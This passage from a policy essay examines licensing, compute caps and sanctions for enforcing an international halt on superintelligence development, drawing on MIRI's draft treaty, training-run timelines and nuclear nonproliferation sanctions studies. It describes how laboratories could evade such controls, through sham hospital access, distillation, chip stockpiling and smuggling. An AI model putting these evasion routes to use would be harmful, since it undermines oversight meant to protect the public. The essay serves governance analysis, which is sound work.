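| Training limit | 10^22 operations per customer per year, counting linked customers as one; a specific licence above that; nothing above 10^24 | Customers cannot split a large run into small ones |
| Hosting | Only in named data centres in member states, under inspection; no export of chips | Members can see the work and stop it |
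| Payment | Through named banks that hold letters of comfort; no approval of individual transfers | Banks have less to fear and less to check |
| Reporting | Quarterly reports from the host on customers, uses and computing time | Inspectors can spot unusual patterns |
| Transfer | No resale or sharing of access; trained models leave the data centre only after inspection | Customers cannot pass tools to a banned laboratory |
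| Expiry | Three years, with a decision on renewal one year before the end; immediate suspension of any customer that cheats | Members can tighten the rules without surprising everyone |

The expiry date is a compromise. A permanent licence would be too risky, because AI changes quickly and a tool that is harmless today may be dangerous in five years. But a very short one, such as the 90-day licence that the Commerce Department repeatedly extended for Huawei's customers, would give a hospital little reason to rely on the service.

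### A tumour detector and a coding assistant

Suppose a group of hospitals in a non-member state wants to train a model that marks possible tumours on scans. The model has 300 million parameters. The hospitals have 500,000 scans, each divided into 10,000 small patches, and the model goes through them all 20 times. It therefore processes 10^11 patches. The same rule of thumb used for GLM-5 gives

6 × (3 × 10^8) × 10^11 ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 operations

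That is under 2 per cent of the general licence's limit. On the earlier assumptions, training would take about 200 chip-hours and cost roughly $400. Inspectors could confirm that the training data are scans and that the finished model only marks them. The model would run on an ordinary computer, so inspectors could let the hospitals take a copy to use on their own machines.

The request is easy to approve, but the payment might still fail, because no bank wants to investigate a foreign hospital for a fee on a $400 payment. A health agency in a member state could pay the host on behalf of many hospitals, so the banks would have only one large customer to check.

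Suppose a software company in the same country wants a general coding assistant for its 20,000 programmers. It would only use an existing model in a member's data centre, so the training limit would not apply.

Programmers could use a permitted coding model for AI research, because a model that writes good software can also write training code, run experiments and help design more efficient algorithms. MIRI's draft would ban much of that research, but its drafters acknowledge that it is harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work than to detect the training of a new one. In August 2025 it was not obvious to them that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of ASI. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so members could not rely on that judgement.

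The host could scan requests for signs of AI research, as AI companies already do for attempts to make biological weapons. But the hospitals' engineers would also ask for training code, and that code would look much like an AI laboratory's. The customer could also train another model on the assistant's answers, a technique called distillation, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing.

The chips are a further problem because the same hardware can run an old model or train a new one. MIRI's draft suggests connecting chips with slow cables, which are enough for running a model but not for large-scale training with 2025 methods. That would stop the host's chips from being misused, but would not affect chips in the non-member state. If the company had been running its own assistant on 1,000 H800s, switching to the foreign service would free those chips for other work. By the earlier estimate, they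 could finish a training run at the 10^24 limit in about seven weeks.

Members should therefore exclude the assistant from the general licence. They might allow it under a specific licence if it were no better than the open-weight models already in circulation. Refusing the company such an assistant would deny it some computing power but very little capability, while providing one would let the host see how the company used it. A better assistant would give a hidden laboratory capability it could not get elsewhere.

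### An inducement or a loophole

MIRI's draft treats access to chips as a reason to join, and giving non-members the same access would remove that reason. But excluding non-members completely would let their governments tell citizens that the halt was a scheme to keep medicine and technology from them, and would give those governments a better excuse to build their own chips. Hospitals and companies that relied on members' services might also press their government not to start a banned project, because they could lose those services if it did.

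A reasonable compromise would allow non-members finished, single-purpose tools and small training runs, and reserve chips, larger runs and the better general models for members. Patients could then benefit from the permitted tools before their government signed, while the country's technology companies would still have a strong reason to want the government to sign.

The objection is that any exemption creates a route for diversion. A laboratory could pose as a hospital or pay a real one for its access. Resolution 2664's good record is only mildly reassuring, because aid agencies can tolerate some benefit to an armed group in order to feed civilians, but governments enforcing a halt in the belief that ASI would kill everyone cannot accept even one successful diversion.

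For small tools, members could limit the damage in advance. If they capped all licensed training for one country at 5 × 10^23 operations a year, its government could divert all of it and still have only half the operations needed for a single run at the limit. Such a cap would not work for the coding assistant. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token. If each of the 20,000 programmers used 2 million tokens a day on a model with 40 billion active parameters, the service would perform 10^24 operations in about ten months of ordinary use.

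## Whether sanctions can act before a training effort finishes

A frontier training run takes about three or four months, and sanctions are very unlikely to change a government's mind in that time. Iran signed its interim nuclear deal 23 months after the law targeting its central bank, and Russia is still fighting in Ukraine after almost five years of sanctions. Sanctions could therefore stop a run only by cutting off something it needs while it is under way. A whole training effort, however, lasts for years and keeps needing new chips, which gives the members of a halt regime much more time.

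### How long a run lasts

Developers seldom disclose how long their training runs take. Epoch AI's records list 95 days for GPT-4, 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Of the models released in 2025, xAI's Grok 3 took 90 days and EXAONE 4.0, a much smaller Korean model, took 133. Figures for 2026 are guesses, and a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) puts outside estimates of the length of the largest runs at three to four months. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. At that rate, Grok 3's 90 days would grow to about 165 by December 2026.

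Runs will probably not grow much beyond nine months, because a run largely keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and starts *T* years before it. A longer run does more computing but starts with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *r*, the useful result is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing for the money. Then *r* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. A project that expected no better chips would have *r* = ln 3 and a best length of almost 11 months. A chip embargo could therefore lead a project to train for longer, which would give members more time to find it.

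### A timeline for a 100-day run

If a laboratory in a non-member state starts a 100-day training run, members have to notice it, agree to act and publish the names of their targets. They may then have to wait out a wind-down period, which gives customers and suppliers time to end existing contracts, and wait for the laboratory to use up what it has already paid for.

| Step | Quick response | Slow response |
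|---|---|---|
| Members notice the run | 14 days | 45 days |
| Governments agree to act | 4 days | 60 days |
| They publish the names | 3 days | 30 days |
| The wind-down period ends | 30 days | 90 days |
| Prepaid computing and supplies run out | 30 days | 90 days |
| **Total** | **81 days** | **315 days** |

These figures are illustrative, but some have precedents. Western governments froze Russia's reserves within four days of the invasion of Ukraine. The United States gave 30 days' notice of its sanctions on the Houthis, and in October 2026 it allowed about 90 days to wind down some dealings with the backers of Linwei Ding's start-up.

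The time needed to notice the run is the least certain figure. Epoch AI explains that analysts can recognise an AI data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. But a centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes also using supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Those methods are meant mainly to locate chips, so members would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

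With the slow response, the run finishes seven months before the sanctions take full effect. The quick response stops the run on day 81, but developers save copies of a model during training, so the laboratory would keep a copy trained with 81 per cent of the planned computing. At the rates of progress used below, the missing computing is equivalent to five or six weeks of progress.

Members could save the most time on the last two steps. If they allowed no wind-down period and the laboratory rented from an American provider, an asset freeze would oblige the provider to end the service even if the laboratory had paid in advance. The quick response would then take 21 days. The provider's lawful customers might lose service too, because a company with no time to check its contracts tends to drop any customer it has doubts about.

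Members would have a better chance of acting in time against a nine-month run, since the quick response would arrive less than a third of the way through. The slow response would still arrive about six weeks after the run ended. Sanctions would be too slow to stop small runs, because a thousand H800 chips could finish one at MIRI's limit in seven weeks.

### What members could interrupt

Rented computing is the easiest input to cut off, because the provider can close the account. Providers can stop other cloud services, such as data storage and code hosting, just as quickly, but a careful laboratory would have copies of its data and code on its own machines. Electricity usually comes from a local utility that takes local currency. Members could cut it off only if the power, or the fuel for it, came from abroad.

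Withholding spare parts would barely affect a single training run. While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips or chip memory caused about half of them. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 2.5 per cent of its chips over 100 days. A laboratory could cover that loss with a small stock of spares.

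Sanctions can't switch off chips that the laboratory has already installed. MIRI's draft would have members develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips to verify their use, but these wouldn't help with chips sold earlier. Once the chips are installed, the laboratory has also spent most of the money. On Epoch AI's figures, running a one-gigawatt data centre for 100 days costs about $250 million, less than 1 per cent of the $38 billion it costs to build. The project therefore has very little left to pay for if financial sanctions begin during a training run.

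### How much time a chip cutoff buys

Members have more opportunities to stop an effort that needs new data centres. According to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Smaller sites can be built much faster. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days by using an old factory.

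Computing hardware is the most expensive part of a data center, and it is installed late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that it accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of each gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after a building's roof is finished to fit out the interior, install servers and networks, and begin operation. If suppliers refused to deliver at that point, the project would have an expensive building with no servers in it.

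A simple model can show how much time this would gain. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. Doubling the chips or doubling the efficiency has the same effect. Suppose a project needs *k* times its present effective compute, its algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, and its hardware grows *g*-fold each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of *a* × *g* a year, and the wait in years is

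ln k ÷ ln(a × g)

If *k* = 10, *a* = 3 and *g* = 2.5, the wait is 1.14 years. This value of *g* is roughly the yearly growth factor for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If members cut off all new hardware, *g* falls to 1 and the wait rises to 2.10 years, a delay of about 11 months. If the cutoff leaks and hardware still grows by half each year (*g* = 1.5), the delay is only about 5 months.

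Smuggled chips matter more to a small project than to a large one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A project that already had $6 billion of chips could grow by half with that much smuggled hardware. One with a gigawatt of servers would need about $15 billion of new chips a year to grow by half, which would be much harder to hide.

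Members gain more time if they act while the project is far from its goal, because the delay is proportional to ln k, where k is the factor of increase the project still needs. A complete cutoff delays a project that needs a hundredfold increase by 23 months, compared with about 11 months for one that needs a tenfold increase. If k = 10 and the project grows normally for six months before the cutoff, the delay falls from about 11 months to 6.

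The outlook is better for a halt led by the United States and China. These two countries have received about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). MIRI's draft estimates that if both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If catching up takes two years, the model implies that this developer needs about 56 times its present effective compute, and that a complete cutoff would add 20 months. This covers only the time to reach today's frontier, and ASI may take much longer.

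### How fast algorithms improve

The delay depends heavily on *a*, and estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers a value of about 6, with a range from 1 to 50, from models' test scores, training compute and release dates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

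MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. It finds that this requirement falls 60-fold a year under one way of combining the results. A non-member project would usually be a follower, able to copy published methods and train on the answers of better models, so a high rate may apply to it at first. But if members have really halted, the project will have nobody left to copy once it catches up with their best models.

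The table applies these estimates to a project that needs ten times its present effective compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Wait without a cutoff | Delay from a complete cutoff | Delay from a leaky cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 years | 23 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.14 years | 11 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 0.85 years | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 0.72 years | 3 to 4 months | Under 2 months |
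| 60 | 0.46 years | About 1 month | Under 1 month |

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress has accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

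Predictions also improve when a developer uses more chips, so this does not mean that *a* has risen sevenfold. In the forum comment, gw gives an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then applied two years of research at once and scaled up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that a change in how the models split text into pieces may have distorted the comparison, although he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

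*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the old rates were a = 3 and g = 2.5, and better algorithms and data caused the whole increase, *a* would now be about 22 and a complete cutoff would gain two months. However, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. A non-member with weaker models would get less of that help, unless it stole a strong model or used an open-weight one.

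Other evidence suggests much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than doubling each year. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and some improvements matter more in larger runs.

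If algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, a hardware cutoff would also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total efficiency gain of about 8-fold in very small runs, whereas an earlier study estimated 22,000-fold for the field over a decade. The paper attributes most of the gain at larger scales to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in one of 10^25. In that case, a project without new chips would miss much of the improvement.

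If the cutoff reduced *a* from 3 to 2, the delay would be 26 months instead of 11. Davidson expects scale to be only a small drag on AI companies' own software progress, because they probably measure gains every few months, and their computing power changes little in that time. The drag could be larger for a project whose hardware stayed fixed for years, but nobody has measured it.

### What the model leaves out

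All the values above are illustrative, and some of the model's omissions make sanctions look weaker than they are. One omission is that chips wear out. At the fault rate Meta recorded, if every fault destroyed a chip, a project without spares would lose about 9 per cent of its chips a year, which would add about two months to the 11-month delay. Sanctions may also shrink the project's budget, forcing it to dismiss researchers or sell computing time.

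Stockpiling has a much larger effect in the other direction. If the project installs an extra year's growth in chips just before the cutoff, it needs only four times its effective compute instead of ten times. A complete cutoff then delays it by about six weeks. State funding could pay for the stockpile and replace revenue lost later.

A laboratory can also shift its existing chips to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. A laboratory in that position could make its final runs up to ten times larger without buying more chips, by giving up experiments and models it would never release. It could do this only once, and it would lose the experiments that improve its algorithms. But if it needed no more than a tenfold increase, a cutoff at that point would come too late.

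Progress does not depend entirely on new pretraining runs. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well. The newer ones were still more capable, though this improvement was about half as fast as that at the open-weight frontier. A project that could not afford another large run might keep improving an old model through later training.

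Growth would probably slow somewhat even without sanctions. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year of lead time. If so, the cutoff would remove less growth than it does in the model.

### Automatic triggers

Members could avoid much of the delay by agreeing on the trigger and penalty in advance, as the middle-power draft proposes, and by preparing the laws and lists of suppliers before any run begins. In the timeline above, this removes the time for agreeing to act and publishing names, which cuts the slow response from 315 days to 225. That is still far too long for a 100-day run.

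Moving the trigger to an earlier event would help much more. If members responded to the start of construction, they would usually have a year or more before the first large run. Even if construction took only 122 days and the run took 100, they would have 222 days before the run ended. The quick response would arrive before the building was ready, while the slow one, even with 90 days saved, would arrive three days after the run ended.

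It is hard to choose an event that clearly shows a forbidden project is under way. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that a state could slowly enlarge its data centres and training runs without crossing an obvious line. The paper is about sabotage and military force, but sanctions have the same problem, although they are easier to raise in small steps. Delaney also gives the counterargument that an unclear line can deter because the other side doesn't know how far it can safely go. An unclear line is less useful for an automatic sanction, since customs officers and banks need to know exactly when to act.

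OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing limits based on pretraining loss, the measure in OpenAI's data. Such limits might work among companies that share their results, but a hostile laboratory would not report its own. Members would need a measure they could observe from outside, such as a site's power supply or chip deliveries. Epoch AI's public database covers only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites, though intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

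A trigger based on construction would also catch ordinary cloud companies. To avoid this, members could ask to inspect any site above a certain size and impose sanctions only if the owner refused for, say, 30 days. Members would then know exactly when the trigger was met, and they would not have to prove what the chips are computing. A government might refuse for reasons unrelated to ASI, such as protecting military secrets, but it would know beforehand that refusing would lead to sanctions.

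Governments can also stop an automatic penalty when it becomes inconvenient. The Commerce Department did this when it postponed the return of its ownership rule for listed companies. Snapback in the Iran deal was harder to stop, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution to prevent it. A halt regime should likewise require a vote of its members to prevent a sanction, so that no single government could postpone it. Each government would still have to enforce the penalty at home, which Russia and China declined to do after snapback.

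### Investors who leave early, and states that do not

For a privately funded project, the threat may be enough. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent on the riskiest part of Anthropic's chip debt. Suppose such a lender saw a 20 per cent chance each year that sanctions would cost it half of what it was owed. It would get back 90 per cent on average, so to earn the same return it would have to charge

1.085 ÷ 0.9 − 1 ≈ 20.6 per cent

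On $38 billion of borrowing, the difference in interest is about $4.6 billion a year. Many lenders would refuse to lend at any interest rate, and the project might never order its chips. Companies have pulled out under the threat of sanctions before. Total gave up its Iranian gas project within three months of President Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal.

A government that considers ASI vital does not need to earn a return on it. China's third national chip fund alone could pay for a one-gigawatt data centre and have money left over, and three Chinese cities invested in Z.ai soon after its listing. Losing loans would force many private laboratories to stop, but a state project could continue despite losing some foreign expertise and paying more for imports.

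The threat of sanctions could still deter the state's suppliers, because a chipmaker that depends on American machines has as much to lose whoever the buyer is. The threat would matter less to a state with its own chip industry, and it would not affect chips already in the country.

If the trigger were announced, the government would also know what to buy beforehand. Huawei stockpiled after its listing in 2019, and in the model an extra year of chips removes most of the delay. To prevent stockpiling, members would have to restrict chip sales to all non-members from the day the halt begins, rather than waiting until they found a suspicious building. Both drafts propose such controls. Sanctions would then serve mainly to punish suppliers and smugglers who broke the controls.

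Some states may already have enough chips for the training run they want. Even if a sanction took effect automatically on the first day of that run, the chips would keep working. MIRI's draft allows sabotage and military strikes in this situation.

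## What studies of hundreds of sanctions show

Iran, North Korea, Russia and Huawei are famous sanctions cases partly because they held out for years. A government that gives way within three weeks of a threat gets much less attention. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, argue that early scholars studied the best-known cases, which had become well known by dragging on without success, and so wrongly concluded that sanctions do not work.

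Researchers have since collected hundreds of cases, many of them obscure. They still disagree about how often sanctions succeed, mainly because they define success differently.

### How often sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the best-known early collection of sanctions cases for their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two scales, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government (the sender) wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a case with 3 on both scales just passed.

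In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the book's 1990 edition and accepted only five. He thought force had settled 18 of them, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had measured what sanctions contributed alongside other pressure, whereas Pape gave them credit only when they worked alone. Pape's standard suits a government that wants to know whether sanctions could replace military strikes, while the original is better for deciding whether to include them in a wider campaign.

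Morgan and his colleagues maintain a larger collection, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which also covers threats that the sender never carried out. The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB, 2025) is more up to date, and its fourth release added 223 cases. Its creators found success rates of 30 to 50 per cent, according to an EXEL Magazine article about their earlier work.

| Collection | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
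|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 2007 edition | 204, from 1914 to 2000 | A combined score of 9 or more | 34% |
| Pape's recount | 115, from the 1990 edition | The target concedes, and force does not explain it | 4% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | The target gives way at least partly | 27% |
| TIES, broad definition | The same | The target gives way or negotiates a settlement | 41% |
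| GSDB | 1,547, from 1950 to 2023 | The sender achieves its declared aims to some degree | 30–50% (earlier work) |

In the TIES rates, 388 cases that were unfinished or had an unknown outcome count as failures. Without those cases, the rates rise to 38 and 56 per cent. The broad definition is generous because it counts settlements as successes, even though the sender usually gives something up too.

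Sanctions may have become less effective. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. They also found that senders increasingly made demands about democracy or human rights, which a government may find harder to grant than a trade concession. Sabatini and Isard (2025) point to enforcement, because governments and companies struggle to coordinate the many sanctions that different jurisdictions now impose.

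### Threats that work

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose can make the policy seem much weaker than it is. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes, and in 60 of them the target yields to the threat. The governments impose sanctions in the other 40, and 12 of those targets then yield. Imposed sanctions succeed in 12 of 40 cases, or 30 per cent, but the policy as a whole succeeds in 72 of 100.

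The effect in TIES is much weaker. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and won a concession or settlement in 314 of them, or 37 per cent. In another 567 cases they only threatened sanctions, and they won a concession or settlement in 262 of them, or 46 per cent. Adding the threats raises the success rate only from 37 to 41 per cent. Unlike the governments in the example, real ones often bluff or lose interest. In the other 305 threat-only cases, the sender gave up, the dispute stalled, or the researchers could not establish a result.

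TIES also leaves out most standing threats, such as an American law that imposes sanctions on any state that tests a nuclear weapon. Morgan and his colleagues had good reason to exclude them, since most states would never have tested a weapon anyway and counting each one as a success would be absurd. But the law may have deterred some states, and those cases are missing from the data.

### States that never started

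The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s but have seldom stopped a programme already under way. States that relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection had too much to lose, so they did not begin. The states that did begin were mostly ones that American sanctions could hardly hurt, so the sanctions failed.

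Imposed sanctions had a poor record. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counts three successes in 22 attempts (14 per cent) to end a programme that had already started, according to a review by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (*Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). Bekaj puts the success rate of nuclear sanctions on their own at 20 to 30 per cent. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started nuclear weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. Miller says that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, although several others have.

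He attributes the change to laws that made the American threat believable. Under these laws, described in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith 2023), a country that receives equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium loses American economic and military aid long before it has a bomb. If it tests one, the Glenn Amendment ends arms sales and government credit, bars American banks from lending to its government, and requires the US government to oppose loans from international lenders. The president can waive some of the earlier penalties, but needs a new law to waive those for a test. A halt regime could similarly impose its first penalties for chip purchases or refused inspections, before a model is finished.

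Other things changed in the 1970s too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export controls a few years later. Miller replies that the treaty did not stop the four programmes that began after it, and that export controls should have held back America's opponents as well as its friends. In his statistical model, treaty membership and dependence on the United States have separate effects.

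Miller's reply is persuasive on export controls, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that American protection, rather than fear of sanctions, kept states from seeking a bomb. The states that depended most on the United States often had its military protection, so they had less need for a bomb. Records of what their leaders thought could help separate the two explanations. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, notes that Miller mostly infers the leaders' thinking from their actions, and he agrees that this is a weakness.

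Even a credible threat works only if the target believes it will not be punished if it complies. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that Washington has damaged that belief. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader.

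### Two programmes that stopped and two that did not

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some 20,000 of its troops. It arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to hold up finance for a nuclear power station and warned that the whole relationship was at risk. About 40,000 American troops were still defending the country against North Korea. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

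Taiwan began working on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised to stop all work on extracting plutonium. When inspectors found irregularities the next year, Washington made Taiwan shut its research reactor temporarily and dismantle a laboratory. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, yet it secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. It stopped for good only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America.

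Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, explains why pressure could work here when it usually fails against a running programme. Imposed or threatened penalties can change a government's mind if they are unexpected or harsher than expected. Both governments had started their programmes before Congress passed the main sanctions laws. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may instead have believed the threats all along but hoped to hide its work, which fits what it did in the 1980s. A halt regime that announced its penalties in advance would probably deter more states, but its penalties would be less likely to surprise those that went ahead.

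Pakistan launched its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. It relied on American aid, which the United States cut in 1977 and 1979. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed aid to resume, and the two countries agreed a package of $3.2 billion. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Pakistan could build a bomb. The book that Davenport reviews calls American policy towards the programme "erratic and dysfunctional". It also notes that China sometimes helped Pakistan, and concludes that threats of sanctions were credible only when other powers agreed with them. Andrew Coe writes that offers of aid failed because Pakistan expected to get the aid whatever it did.

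India depended much less on the United States. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with stricter laws, but President Carter used a waiver to keep sending India reactor fuel. India tested again in May 1998, and the Glenn Amendment penalties followed automatically. Pakistan saw this happen, turned down an American offer of aid and aircraft, and tested its own devices 17 days after India's first test that month.

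According to Highsmith, the Glenn Amendment was known as a "death sentence" because the president could not waive it. But Congress began to authorise waivers within months, and President Bush lifted most of the remaining penalties in September 2001, when he wanted help from India and Pakistan after the 9/11 attacks. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their usual rules.

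India's government had judged correctly that the penalties would not last, and others making the same judgement today can look to its example. *Liberal norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025) finds that American efforts to dissuade South Korea from seeking a bomb have only partly succeeded, and people there are again discussing one. The paper describes Washington's likely response to a South Korean bomb as unclear, since it accommodated both Israel and India. Members of a halt regime would also sometimes need a non-member's help, and might then waive even an automatic penalty.

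### What makes success more likely

Studies often contradict one another about which sanctions work, and a factor that matters only when a statistical model includes certain others is a weak basis for policy. To find out which results hold up, *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested every combination of 18 possible causes of success, using 262,143 models and 842 cases from an earlier version of TIES.

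Two factors passed the test for both threats and imposed sanctions. Success was more likely when the cost to the target was major or severe, and when the senders acted through an international institution. These are still correlations. For example, the people who judged the costs may have known how each case ended, and an institution may be more willing to act in cases that look winnable.

**Multilateral support.** Among TIES cases with a known outcome, 51 per cent of sanctions with several senders succeeded under the strict definition, compared with 31 per cent of those with one. But Bapat and his colleagues found that having several senders had no systematic effect once they allowed for other factors. An institution that makes its members comply may therefore matter more than how many members it has. Historical evidence also favours unity. Connolly (2023), in *Between War and Words*, describes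 how Britain, which dominated world shipping and finance in 1914, tried to cut Germany off from global commerce. The disruption was so great that the cabinet soon retreated from a total blockade, and an effective allied campaign took another two years. A halt regime therefore needs a common sanctions list, which neither draft agreement provides, more urgently than it needs many members.

**Third countries.** None of the 18 factors measures how much of the lost trade other countries take over. The political scientist Bryan Early found in 2011 that this kind of trade made American sanctions less likely to succeed. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*, by Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, finds that falling trade costs may offset the effects of Western sanctions on Russia.

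**Economic dependence.** Imposed sanctions were more likely to work on a target that traded heavily with the sender, but the result was statistically significant in only about half the models. Threats showed no clear pattern. These results seem to conflict with Miller's view that dependent states are the easiest to deter, but both could be true, because a dependent state that never starts a nuclear programme never enters the TIES data.

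**Alliances and regime type.** Earlier studies disagreed on whether sanctions work better, worse or equally well against allies. Daniel Drezner, who found that they work better, argues that a government concedes more readily when it expects few future conflicts with the sender, because the concession is then less likely to weaken it in the next dispute. Bapat and his colleagues found that alliances had no systematic effect. The evidence on democracies is also mixed, although in Bapat and his colleagues' models sanctions were, if anything, less successful against democratic targets.

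**The size of the demand.** In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, 51 per cent of attempts to win a modest policy change succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of all other attempts, including those to change a regime or weaken a military. Bapat and his colleagues found that success was more likely over all their cases when the issue was less important, but they report the opposite for threats alone. Their group of important issues ranges from human rights to weapons proliferation, so their results are a poor guide to any one of those issues.

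**Financial sanctions.** Threats to freeze assets or cut aid worked less often than threats of other sanctions, but freezes and aid cuts that were imposed worked more often than other imposed sanctions. Neither result was fully robust. Because the researchers grouped freezes with aid cuts, the results may reflect how poor countries respond to losing aid more than how a laboratory would respond to losing its bank account.

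Half the TIES cases with a known end finished within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. The average was 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 in the Hufbauer collection, which leaves out most threats and minor disputes. A short case is not necessarily a success, because cases also end when the sender gives up. The TIES average also excludes unfinished cases, some of which had already lasted for decades.

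### Secondary sanctions are harder to count

The large collections contain little evidence about secondary sanctions. TIES has categories for embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans, but none for threats against third-country banks, and each of its cases must have a state as its target. If such a threat made 50 banks stop serving Russia but Russia kept fighting, a collection that counts only the government's response would record one failure and leave out the 50 banks that complied.

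Newer research mostly measures effects on trade and payments. A 2025 study by Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov, for example, examines Russian importers' move to the yuan. Such work can show whether a bank or trader changed its behaviour, but not how often sanctions achieve their political demands, because it follows one target and that target has not yielded. A halt regime that mainly wanted to buy time might still learn more from the effect on suppliers than from a success rate.

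### A great power and a decisive technology

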